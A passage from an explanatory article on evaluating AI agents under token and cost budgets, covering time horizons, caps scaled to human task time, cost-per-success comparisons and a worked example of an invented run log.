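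The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most warnings came in the last fifth. After training, a small model, Qwen-7B, distinguished feasible tasks from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%, but its estimated ranges still contained the true cost at most 47% of the time.

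Even late warnings were useful. Stopping a run when the model labelled the task impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and lowered the success rate by between 1.6 and 4.2 points. To see how this could affect the average runtime, suppose that half of all runs succeed and that a failed run uses twice as many tokens as a successful one. Without early stopping, the average number of tokens used per success is 3 times that of a successful run. With early stopping, this multiple falls to about 2.7 for the smallest saving and largest loss of successes, and to about 1.8 for the largest saving and smallest loss. Asking for an estimate after every turn would use up part of the saving.

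Lin and colleagues measured what the models predicted, not how they behaved under a stated limit, but their results suggest how adaptation could go wrong. An agent that expects to need 200,000 more tokens when it needs 500,000 will have no reason to switch to a simpler plan until it is too late to finish one.

### One long run or several short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them all on one long run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten runs did better on average at the full budget. For this comparison they reused the existing long runs instead of making new ones, and counted a success only if it came within the first 1 million tokens.

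If c of n recorded runs succeeded within the allowance, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them succeeded is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in ten runs, for example, a pair of runs contains at least one success 53% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues had at most ten runs per model and task, so in their ten-run figures a single lucky success is enough to count the task as solved.

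The comparison may still underestimate what short runs can achieve. At the full budget, the long run finishes as planned, while each short run is the first tenth of a run planned for a much larger budget. Ten runs planned for 1 million tokens each, perhaps at lower effort, might start to beat the long run at a smaller total budget. The difference depends on how much the models adapt to their budgets, which the existing runs cannot show.

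On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget. The rank correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench, but each correlation is based on only six models. Newer models may make better use of a long run, but they also solve more tasks in one run, which leaves less to gain from further attempts.

The unit of the budget also affects this choice. In the earlier example, where the record grows by 2,000 tokens per step, one run of 100 steps reads 10.1 million tokens. Ten runs sharing that many tokens can take 31 steps each, or 310 in total, because each starts with a short record. If the budget is 100 steps instead, they get only ten steps each. If the budget is clock time, the ten runs can proceed in parallel, each for as long as the single run could.

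## What happens when harder tasks need larger budgets?

A budget of 2.5 million tokens is generous for a five-minute repair and probably far too small for a month-long project. Optimisation researchers face the same problem with functions of different dimension. COCO never pools results across dimensions, while Moré and Wild's data profiles pool them only after dividing each runtime by n + 1, where n is the number of variables.

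### Dividing by the size of the problem

Ragonneau (2022), in *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software*, explains the choice of n + 1. An optimiser needs that many evaluations to estimate a function's slope in every direction, one at the current point and one for each variable. A runtime of 30 units is therefore enough for 30 such estimates, whatever the number of variables.

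Dividing the number of evaluations by n + 1, where n is the number of variables, makes problems comparable only if runtimes grow roughly in proportion to n, which depends on the algorithm. In Ragonneau's tests, NEWUOA began with 2n + 1 points, which is 21 evaluations (1.9 units of n + 1) for ten variables and 101 (2.0 units) for 50. UOBYQA fits a complete quadratic surface, which takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 points, or 66 evaluations (6 units) for ten variables and 1,326 (26 units) for 50. After the division, NEWUOA's initial evaluations are almost the same for both problem sizes, but UOBYQA's are still more than four times as high for 50 variables as for ten.

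Hansen and colleagues recommend showing such differences by plotting average runtime divided by the dimension n against n, with both axes logarithmic. A flat line means runtime grows in proportion to dimension, and a rising line means it grows faster.

### What is the size of an AI task?

An AI task has no number of variables, and the length of an agent's run is a poor substitute because it also depends on the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If an evaluator divided each agent's tokens by the number of steps it took, an agent that took 80 steps could look as efficient as one that took 20.

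Most evaluators use human time instead, meaning how long a skilled person needs for the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

People fail too, so these measurements include censored runs. METR (2026) leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but acknowledges that counting them as lower limits on completion time would increase the estimated task lengths. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 6 hours. COCO's average runtime divides the total time, including the failed attempt, by the number of successes, which gives 21/2 = 10.5 hours.

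AISI has tested whether human time predicts the number of tokens an agent needs. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each task against the task's human time. The software data came from 20 models and the cyber data from 11. In both sets the relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens = c × (human time)^e,

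with a fitted exponent e of about 0.7 to 1.0. If e is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If e is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

AISI's illustrative figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. They are very rough. If token use grows with task length raised to a power of at most 1, a 40-hour week of work should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, but AISI's figures imply about a thousand times as many.

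Using only the success with the fewest tokens leaves out much of the wasted effort, but it introduces two biases. Agents solve short tasks more often, and the lowest token count among 50 successes on a short task will usually be below the count for the only success on a long one. This makes the fitted line too steep. Token limits make it too shallow, because long tasks that no agent solved within the limit are missing from the data. The direction of the relationship is probably right, but the exponent is less certain.

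### A cap that excludes the longest tasks

Suppose every task needs exactly 20,000 tokens for each minute it would take a human. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then covers tasks of up to 125 minutes, and no model can solve a longer one, whatever its ability.

A hypothetical suite has 100 tasks, 20 at each of five lengths. Model V solves any task if it has enough tokens. Model U is equally good at tasks of up to two hours but can't solve longer ones, however large the budget.

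| Human time (minutes) | Tokens needed (million) | U, cap of 2.5 million | V, cap of 2.5 million | U, cap of 20 million | V, cap of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 300 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 900 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All tasks | | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

With the smaller cap, the two models have identical results on every task.

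The cap does not distort the cumulative curve below 2.5 million tokens, so the share of tasks solved within 1 million, for example, is correct. But the 40 unfinished tasks are hard to judge from the 60 finished ones. Standard methods for censored data assume that whatever stops a run is unrelated to how long the run would have taken. If a power cut had stopped 40 runs at random, the other 60 would be a fair guide to them. Here the 40 unfinished tasks are the 40 longest. Leaving them out gives both models a score of 100%, which is correct for V but 40 points too high for U. Counting them as failures gives both 60%, which correctly describes U's ability but is 40 points too low for V.

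Real tasks do not have such a sharp boundary. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, succeeded in every run on five of the six cyber tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Mythos Preview did so on all six. The table compares those tasks with two much larger tasks AISI describes: The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, and MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds existing software from scratch.

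| Work | Tokens | Human time | Tokens per human minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | At most 2.5 million | More than 8 hours | Less than 5,300 |
| The Last Ones, full completion | At least 30 million | About 20 hours | At least 25,000 |
| MirrorCode, largest runs | Up to 1 billion | "Weeks", taken here as four | Up to about 104,000 |

The rate for The Last Ones is close to the invented 20,000, but the rate for the long cyber tasks is at least four times lower. An evaluator who used 20,000 to predict what those two models could do within 2.5 million tokens would have ruled out tasks that the models solved every time.

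The length of task that a token cap allows also depends heavily on the exponent. If a one-minute task needs 20,000 tokens and the exponent is 1, a cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for tasks of up to 125 minutes. If the exponent is 0.7, the same cap is enough for tasks of up to about 990 minutes, or 16.5 hours.

### Why the combined curve rises so smoothly

The steady rise in AISI's success rates with each doubling of the budget may reflect the mix of tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, provides evidence for this. On a given task, the number of tokens that successful runs need varies little on a logarithmic scale, so the success curve for that task climbs fairly abruptly. The combined curve rises smoothly because the curves for individual tasks climb at different budgets.

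This also explains why several short runs are a poor replacement for a long one on such tasks. Suppose successful runs on a task need between 7 and 14 million tokens. Ten runs of 1 million tokens each will all fail, while one run of 10 million can succeed. If runtimes were exponentially distributed, the chance of at least one success would be the same either way.

Large budgets are expensive for the evaluator. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues studied has 107 tasks, with five runs of each and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, so it can use up to 26.75 billion tokens per model. They found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, using less than a thousandth of that maximum. Predicting which long tasks a model will solve is harder, because new models solve tasks that earlier models did not, and Jorgensen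 and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones.

### Time horizons

The share of tasks solved depends on the mix of task lengths in the suite. A time horizon avoids much of this dependence. The evaluator fixes the budget and a success rate, such as 50% or 80%, and finds the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model's success rate falls to that level.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. With human time h on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

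p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β),

where p(h) is the predicted success rate, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(h) to 80% gives an 80% time horizon of H / 4^(1/β). If H is 2 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

If an evaluator adds 100 one-minute tasks that every model solves, all the scores rise, but the horizons should hardly move, because the curve already predicts success on tasks that short. This advantage over a plain average depends on the logistic curve having the right shape. METR points out that, because the fit has only two parameters, a new model can have a lower 80% horizon even if it does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones. For example, the fitted curve might become flatter, with H rising to 2.5 hours and β falling to 0.7, and the 80% horizon would then drop from 30 minutes to about 21.

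A 50% success rate at a given length can also hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure would help only on the mixed third. Simulated restarts that drew runs from the whole group would therefore be misleading, even though the tasks take people similar amounts of time.

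Time-horizon estimates are also quite uncertain. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### The horizon depends on the budget

If longer tasks need more tokens, a token cap shortens the measured horizon. AISI estimated 80% horizons on its cyber tasks at different caps. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published its earlier trend, so the 14-hour figure was probably extrapolated from the fitted curve.

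If the cap were the only obstacle, raising it by a factor of 20 would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 20 if the exponent is 1, and by about 72 if it is 0.7. The actual factors were only about six and seven. The models were therefore probably failing long tasks at 50 million tokens for reasons other than the cap, although the suite has too few long tasks to be sure.

The cap also affects the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a measure that doubles every five months at the small cap would double about every three months at the large one. One would expect this if newer models are the ones that can make use of a long run, because an older model that lacks the skill for a ten-hour task gains nothing from more tokens.

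AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-term trend. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often on even the longest tasks that the fitted curve does not fall to 80%, so there is no horizon to report. The low cap keeps old and new models comparable and makes the tasks harder. The resulting horizon is specific to that budget, and AISI says it understates what the models can do.

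METR instead checks that each model has had enough tokens. Budgets can differ between models, so a rise in METR's time horizon can partly reflect larger budgets. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The agreement is encouraging but does not show that the budget is unimportant, because the two estimates use different kinds of tasks and different rules for setting budgets.

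### Are longer tasks making AI more expensive?

If horizons lengthen and long tasks need more tokens, frontier runs will cost more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in December 2025 that the cost might be rising faster than the horizon. He took a METR graph of the time horizon each model reached at each spending limit, and divided the limit by the horizon to get an hourly cost. By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour at a 45-minute horizon and $120 at two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were growing exponentially, but cautioned that the OpenAI prices were estimates.

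Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a bill can grow because the task is larger or because the model costs more relative to a person doing the same task. Suppose last year's model did a one-hour task for $3 when a person would have charged $100, and this year's model does a four-hour task for $12 when a person would charge $400. The bill has quadrupled, but the model still costs 3% as much as the person. If this year's model had needed $12 for the one-hour task, it would have cost 12% as much as the person.

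AI moves closer to the point where a person is cheaper only when its cost rises as a share of human cost. Greenblatt expected that most progress in 2025 had come from completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. He allowed for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs clarified the question but could not settle it, because they used invented data.

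In the discussion that followed, Ord said that METR's curves rose even faster at small budgets than Greenblatt had assumed, with horizons sometimes growing as the fifth power of spending. He also noted that the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model was not cheaper at every horizon. Greenblatt answered that the curves came from cut-off runs, which do not show the best a model could do with a given budget. GPT-5 sometimes submitted nothing until its budget had almost run out, so it appeared to achieve very little at small budgets. Ord accepted the point. Late answers may also explain some of the steep early growth, because an agent that submits late seems to go from failure to success all at once.

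A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog used METR's run data to test the disagreement. For each model, it compared the token cost of successful runs on tasks near the model's 50% horizon with the cost of a person doing the same tasks. Current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this percentage had not risen from one model to the next. When the models' spending was capped at levels from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, the doubling time of the horizon stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months.

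The analysis also identified a flaw in Ord's hourly cost. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. The spending limit has to be high enough to cover those long tasks, but Ord divided it by the shorter horizon. In optimisation benchmarking terms, the two numbers in the ratio come from different problems. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range required a limit of more than $10 per task.

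The 3% figure covers only successful runs. At the 50% horizon, there is on average one failure for every success, so if failed runs cost twice as much as successful ones, the cost per success is 9% of the human cost, excluding the cost of checking the answers. Including failures in the data raised the shares noticeably for OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed most others little. Prices also had to be estimated from total token counts, assuming equal amounts of input and output. Agents mostly read cheap cached input, so the true costs may be lower.

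The later analysis is more convincing than Ord's calculation about the cost of work near the horizon, because it compares the model and the person on the same tasks. Ord's concern is more convincing for tasks beyond the horizon. If a model could have solved a long task only at several times the human cost, the task would appear in METR's data as a failure, and an analysis of successes would leave it out.

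### Separate curves for each difficulty band

The simplest remedy is to group the tasks by how long they take humans and draw a separate curve for each group, as COCO does for each dimension. The groups might be under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. In the invented suite, the curves for the two shorter groups would reach 100% well before the cap, while the curve for the longest would still be at zero. The evaluator could then report that the cap had made the longest tasks untestable, rather than that both models had failed them.

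Dividing tasks into bands quickly leaves too few in each. AISI's cyber suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a single task moves that band's curve by almost 17 percentage points. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each band. Wider bands contain more tasks but again mix tasks that need different budgets. In a band from 2 to 16 hours, the number of tokens needed could differ by a factor of eight between tasks.

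The dimension of every COCO function is known exactly, but human task times are estimates, and an error can put a task in the wrong band. AISI has given the human time for The Last Ones as 14 hours in one publication and roughly 20 in another.

### Tokens per human minute

The counterpart of the data profile divides each runtime by the task's human time. If a model needs T tokens for a task that takes a person h minutes, the curve shows

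d(α) = share of tasks for which T/h ≤ α.

This keeps all the tasks on one graph. Given a price per token and an hourly wage, α also converts to the share of human cost that Greenblatt wanted to compare.

A common token cap is a problem because it ends each task's curve at a different number of tokens per human minute. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a ten-minute task can use up to 250,000 tokens per human minute, but a 900-minute task can use only about 2,800. Beyond 2,800, the curve can no longer include successes on the longest tasks, so a model that solves only short tasks quickly may look the same as one that could solve everything. The evaluator would have to allow 18 million tokens to cover the 900-minute tasks up to the 20,000 tokens per minute they need.

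Dividing by human time also assumes an exponent of 1. If the true exponent is 0.7, the number of tokens per human minute falls by a factor of about 6.4 between one-minute and eight-hour tasks. The same model would then look more efficient on a suite of long tasks than on a suite of short ones. An evaluator can check for this with Hansen and colleagues' plot, by putting tokens per human minute on one axis and human time on the other and seeing whether the line is flat. If it slopes, dividing by h^0.7, or whatever exponent fits, would be fairer, though harder to explain to a user.

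METR defines a related measure in money, the human cost of reaching a score divided by the agent's cost of reaching it. It notes that this ratio is the same at every score only if the human and agent cost curves differ by a constant factor. If agents are cheap relative to humans for a rough solution but expensive for an excellent one, the ratio depends on the chosen target.

### A cap for each task

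An evaluator can also scale the cap itself with the time a human needs for the task. At 60,000 tokens per human minute, three times the rate that the invented tasks need, a ten-minute task gets 0.6 million tokens and a 900-minute task gets 54 million. Every task in the suite can then be solved within its cap. Running every task once uses at most 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 5.4 billion if every task had the largest cap.

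With scaled caps, the human times affect the runs as well as the analysis. If the evaluator mistakenly recorded a 300-minute task as taking an hour, its cap would be 3.6 million tokens when it needs 6 million. On discovering the mistake, she would have to run the task again, whereas with one large cap for all tasks she could correct the graph without a new run.

Scaled caps are also unfair to agents on work that people do quickly and machines do slowly. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer use, 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for people were hard for agents. For instance, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do so reliably. A minimum cap for every task, such as 2 million tokens, would avoid this problem on most short tasks.

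An agent that knows its scaled cap can infer something about the task. With 54 million tokens, for example, it can infer that a quick answer is probably wrong. A real user may have no estimate of human time to pass on, in which case the agent gets help in the test that it would not have in real use.

METR points out that a fixed budget for every task is a different condition from an average budget that can shift between tasks. In the invented suite, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, V uses 56 million tokens on the 60 tasks it solves and 100 million on the 40 it can't finish. If V could have concentrated those 100 million tokens on fewer tasks, it could also have solved 16 of the 300-minute ones, for a total of 76. A company's monthly budget may be closer to a shifting average than to a fixed cap per task, provided that someone can tell in advance which tasks are worth the tokens.

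### How far can human time be trusted?

All of these remedies depend on human time, which predicts the length of an agent's run better than its success. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents took at most 150 steps on 20.8% of the tasks that were easy for people and on none of the hard ones. The share of tasks that agents found hard rose less sharply, from 44.4% of those easy for people to 76.3% of those hard for people. A cap scaled to human time may therefore be reasonable even in a field where a time horizon would summarise ability poorly.

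The relationship between human time and success also varies between fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A suite that mixed the two fields could put a quick software fix in the same band as a screen task that is almost impossible for the models. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR has no explanation for this.

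Even within one field, the results depend on whose times are used and how they are averaged. METR says that different reasonable conventions could change its horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. If all the times are wrong by the same factor, comparisons between models still hold. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because newer models are the ones that solve long tasks. METR had only estimates, not human timings, for most of its longer tasks, and it concedes that a consistent error in those estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

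### Difficulty measured from the models' own results

Without data on how long tasks take people, an evaluator can call a task hard if most models fail it. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, measured difficulty by the tested models' median success rate. On three of six benchmarks, they found that newer models' gains in the share of tasks solved were significantly larger on harder tasks.

Part of that result follows from how difficulty is defined. With six models, a task has a median success rate of zero only if at least four of them always fail it. If newer models are generally better, the one or two that succeed will usually be new. A median of 100% requires at least four models to always solve the task, which leaves little room for improvement. Newer models' gains therefore tend to appear on the tasks classed as hard. The definition can't be the whole explanation, because gains on Humanity's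 Last Exam and HealthBench were not concentrated on hard tasks.

The difficulty measure also depends on the budget. If a cap of 2.5 million tokens stops every model before it finishes a simple but very long task, the task gets the highest difficulty rating, and the evaluator may conclude that the models lack the ability to do it. Because the rating comes from those same capped runs, the evaluator can't use it to tell whether the task was too hard or the budget too small.

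COCO's targets based on a reference algorithm suggest a way to avoid this circularity. The evaluator can rate the difficulty of tasks with one group of models, at a large budget, and compare a different group on them. The average number of tokens an older model needed for a task, over many runs, could then replace human time as the measure of difficulty. Token counts are closer to the way agents work, but they are unavailable for tasks the older model never solved, and those are often the tasks on which newer models differ.

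## Which measure suits which decision, and what should a report contain?

In a July 2026 note, METR starts from two curves for a single task. The curve s_A(x) gives the agent's score after it has spent x, and s_H(x) gives a person's score for the same spending. METR then defines several measures that each reduce the two curves to one number, but mostly avoids recommending one measure over another.

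On an invented task, an agent gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in spending, from 0 at $1 to 60 at $1,000, so s_A(x) = 20 × log₁₀ x. A person gains one point for every $10, so s_H(x) = x/10. METR draws its curves in roughly these shapes because it thinks agents have flatter returns to spending than people on most of today's tasks.

| Measure | Definition | Value on the invented task | No usable value if |
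|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | s_A(b) for a chosen budget b | 40 points at $100 | the evaluator tested only below b |
| Score at the plateau | s_A(x) where the slope falls below a chosen level | None | the curve keeps rising |
| Expenditure at fixed score | Smallest x with s_A(x) ≥ τ | $316 for 50 points | the agent never reaches τ |
| Returns to expenditure | Slope of the curve, on logarithmic axes if they straighten it | 20 points per tenfold increase | no choice of axes straightens the curve |
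| Expenditure-adjusted score | Free score worth as much as using the agent at its best budget | 30 points, if a point is worth $10 | nobody can put a price on a point |
| Continuous time horizon | What a person needs to match s_A(b) | $400 for b = $100 | no person matches the agent |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest x with s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | About $548 | the agent is ahead at every budget |
| Saving relative to a person | Largest gap between the human cost of s_A(x) and x | About $301, at x = $87 | no person matches the agent |
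| Human-relative cost | Human cost of τ divided by the agent's cost of τ | 4 at 40 points, 0.6 at 60 | either of them never reaches τ |

METR's list also includes its time horizon, which needs pass/fail results from many tasks.

In the last row, the agent costs a quarter as much as the person at 40 points but two thirds more at 60 points, a reversal that a single number can leave out. The expenditure horizon is about $548, and a buyer with more than that to spend does better with the person. METR warns that this horizon becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes.

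### Reporting the score at a plateau

Many evaluators avoid choosing a budget by raising the limit until the score stops improving, and then report that score. METR did so in its original study of time horizons. The appeal is that this score should reflect the model and not the cap. METR considers it roughly equivalent to the score at the highest reasonable budget.

The invented agent has no plateau, and whether a real agent has one depends on how flat the evaluator requires the curve to be. Models may also level off at very different budgets. If one levels off at 50% after 3 million tokens and another at 55% after 30 million, a table of plateau scores ranks the second higher without showing that it needed ten times as many tokens. Publishing the budget beside each plateau score makes this difference visible.

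AISI is working on a related idea, the "minimum informative budget", and checks whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more compute. Reach counts the tasks a model can solve, regardless of how often it solves them, so a budget can pass this check while the success rate is still rising. The check may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, but not for a customer who needs it to work reliably. It also has to be repeated for each generation of models, since newer ones tend to make better use of large budgets.

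### Safety thresholds

Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know its success rate at the largest budget a capable misuser might spend. If the evaluator can't afford to test at that budget, the score at the highest tested budget is only a lower bound, unless the success rate has stopped rising as the budget grows. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. McFadyen and colleagues also want success rates at low budgets, because these indicate what people with few resources could do.

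A misuser can also try again. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so $10,000 would pay for 1,000 of them. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed with a probability of about 99%. (This assumes that the misuser can recognise a success and that failed attempts don't give him away.)

Few evaluations could detect a success rate that low. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) calculates that after 30 independent trials with no failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate still extends to 11.6%. The same upper limit applies to the success rate after 30 trials with no successes. A report of "0 out of 30" should therefore include that limit, particularly if someone will read it as evidence of safety.

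### Choosing a product

A buyer who can check the results and retry wants the lowest cost per success at the quality she needs. Agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in this cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a 2026 article on evaluation costs, gives an example from Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. One agent scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. That is about $13 per solved task for the first agent and $1.36 for the second.

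Cost per success can point the wrong way if a person has to repair each failure. METR cites a formula for this case, in which the model tries once, an expert reviews the result and a person redoes the work if necessary:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of a person.

Suppose reviewing a model's output costs $15, and a person charges $100 to do the task if the model fails. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time has an expected total cost of $57 per task. One that costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time has an expected total cost of $65.50, even though its own cost per success is $1, compared with $3.33 for the first model.

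Some buyers need the same job to succeed every time. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the same article reports that the success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when all eight runs must succeed. If every task had a 60% chance of success, only about 2% of tasks would pass all eight runs, so the agent must be reliable on some tasks and poor on others. A buyer whose work resembles the reliable group could get much better results than the average.

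### Falling prices and progress between generations

Measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper requires a fixed score. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. He tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several score thresholds. He multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens used, because a model with cheap tokens may need more of them.

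The median result was a 73-fold fall in cost per year. An average that gives more weight to the more precisely estimated slopes is about 32,000, but leaving out one threshold reduces that average to 27. Ruiloba Portilla traces the outlier to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that was very expensive to run, and also cites estimates by the research group Epoch that range from 9 to 900 across benchmarks. Because the rate depends heavily on the chosen target, a report should give the rate for each threshold.

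A fixed score also misses work that no earlier model could do at any budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations under one protocol, at matched budgets over a large shared range. Someone tracking progress can then see whether a new model does better across the whole range or only at large budgets. AISI now reports reach and reliability against budget, partly so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that gave it too few resources.

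### The case for one headline number

A single score at a single budget is easy to produce and report, and evaluators can compare it across years if they keep the budget fixed. If the curve of score against budget is nearly flat, as on HealthBench, a report loses little by leaving out the other budgets. A regulator with a threshold also needs a single number to compare with it, because two crossing curves don't give a yes-or-no answer.

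The case is stronger because large evaluations are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. According to the same article on evaluation costs, running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, which few universities or journalists could afford.

Long and repeated runs make an evaluation expensive, and drawing a curve from them adds little to the expense. If the agent doesn't adapt to its limit, the same runs also give the results for smaller budgets. Evaluators therefore mainly have to choose how high to set the cap. A headline number can include its most important qualifications in a few words, for example "47% at 10 million tokens per run, still rising".

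Evaluators can also run fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a program that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. It flags the need for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, where the purpose of the test may be to find a single rare success. The savings would be smaller for an evaluator who planned only five runs per task. A precise success rate also doesn't guarantee a precise cost per success, since a few very long runs can account for most of the cost.

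### A worked example: the run log

In an invented evaluation, models F and G each make five runs at each of six tasks. Tasks 1 to 3 take a skilled person less than an hour, and tasks 4 to 6 take at least four hours. Each run is capped at 10 million tokens, and neither model is told the cap. An automatic test checks each submission, the model receives the result, and the run ends at the first correct submission.

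The table gives the tokens used in each run, in millions. Brackets mark failed runs. Those marked (10) reached the cap, and in the other failed runs the model gave up.

| Task | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, (1.0) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, (1.3), (1.4) | 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, (10) |
| 4 | 3, 5, (2), (2), (4) | 4, 5, 6, 7, (10) |
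| 5 | 6, (2), (3), (3), (4) | 5, 8, 9, (10), (10) |
| 6 | (2), (2), (3), (3), (4) | 9, (10), (10), (10), (10) |

Counting the successes within each budget gives a success curve for each difficulty band:

| Tokens per run | F, short tasks | G, short tasks | F, long tasks | G, long tasks | F, all | G, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 53% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 1 million | 80% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 27% |
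| 2 million | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 47% |
| 5 million | 80% | 93% | 13% | 20% | 47% | 57% |
| 10 million | 80% | 93% | 20% | 53% | 50% | 73% |

F leads by 13 points at 1 million tokens, and G leads by 23 at 10 million. Nearly all of G's gain on F after 2 million tokens comes from the long tasks.

Why the runs stopped affects how to read the right-hand end of the curve. All eight of G's failed runs reached the cap, so its 53% on long tasks is a lower bound. F gave up in all 15 of its failed runs, so a higher cap would have changed nothing. F had one success between 5 and 10 million tokens, so the slope rule used by McFadyen and colleagues would class it, like G, as still improving. Readers therefore need the stopping reasons to tell that F had finished.

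The result is similar for reach, defined here as the number of tasks a model has solved in at least two runs. F's reach is four tasks at both 5 million and 10 million tokens, while G's rises from four to five. The cap therefore looks informative for F, but the evaluator has no evidence yet that it is high enough for G.

### Cost per success by task

On task 4, F used 16 million tokens in total and succeeded twice, or 8 million tokens per success. The table gives the same figure for every task.

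| Task | F (million tokens per success) | G (million tokens per success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 18.00 | 14.00 |
| 6 | No success | 49.00 |

F needs fewer tokens on the short tasks. The models tie on task 4 because F stops early on attempts that fail, which offsets G succeeding twice as often. If G's tokens cost half as much as F's, G would be cheaper on every task except tasks 1 and 3, and the models would tie on task 1.

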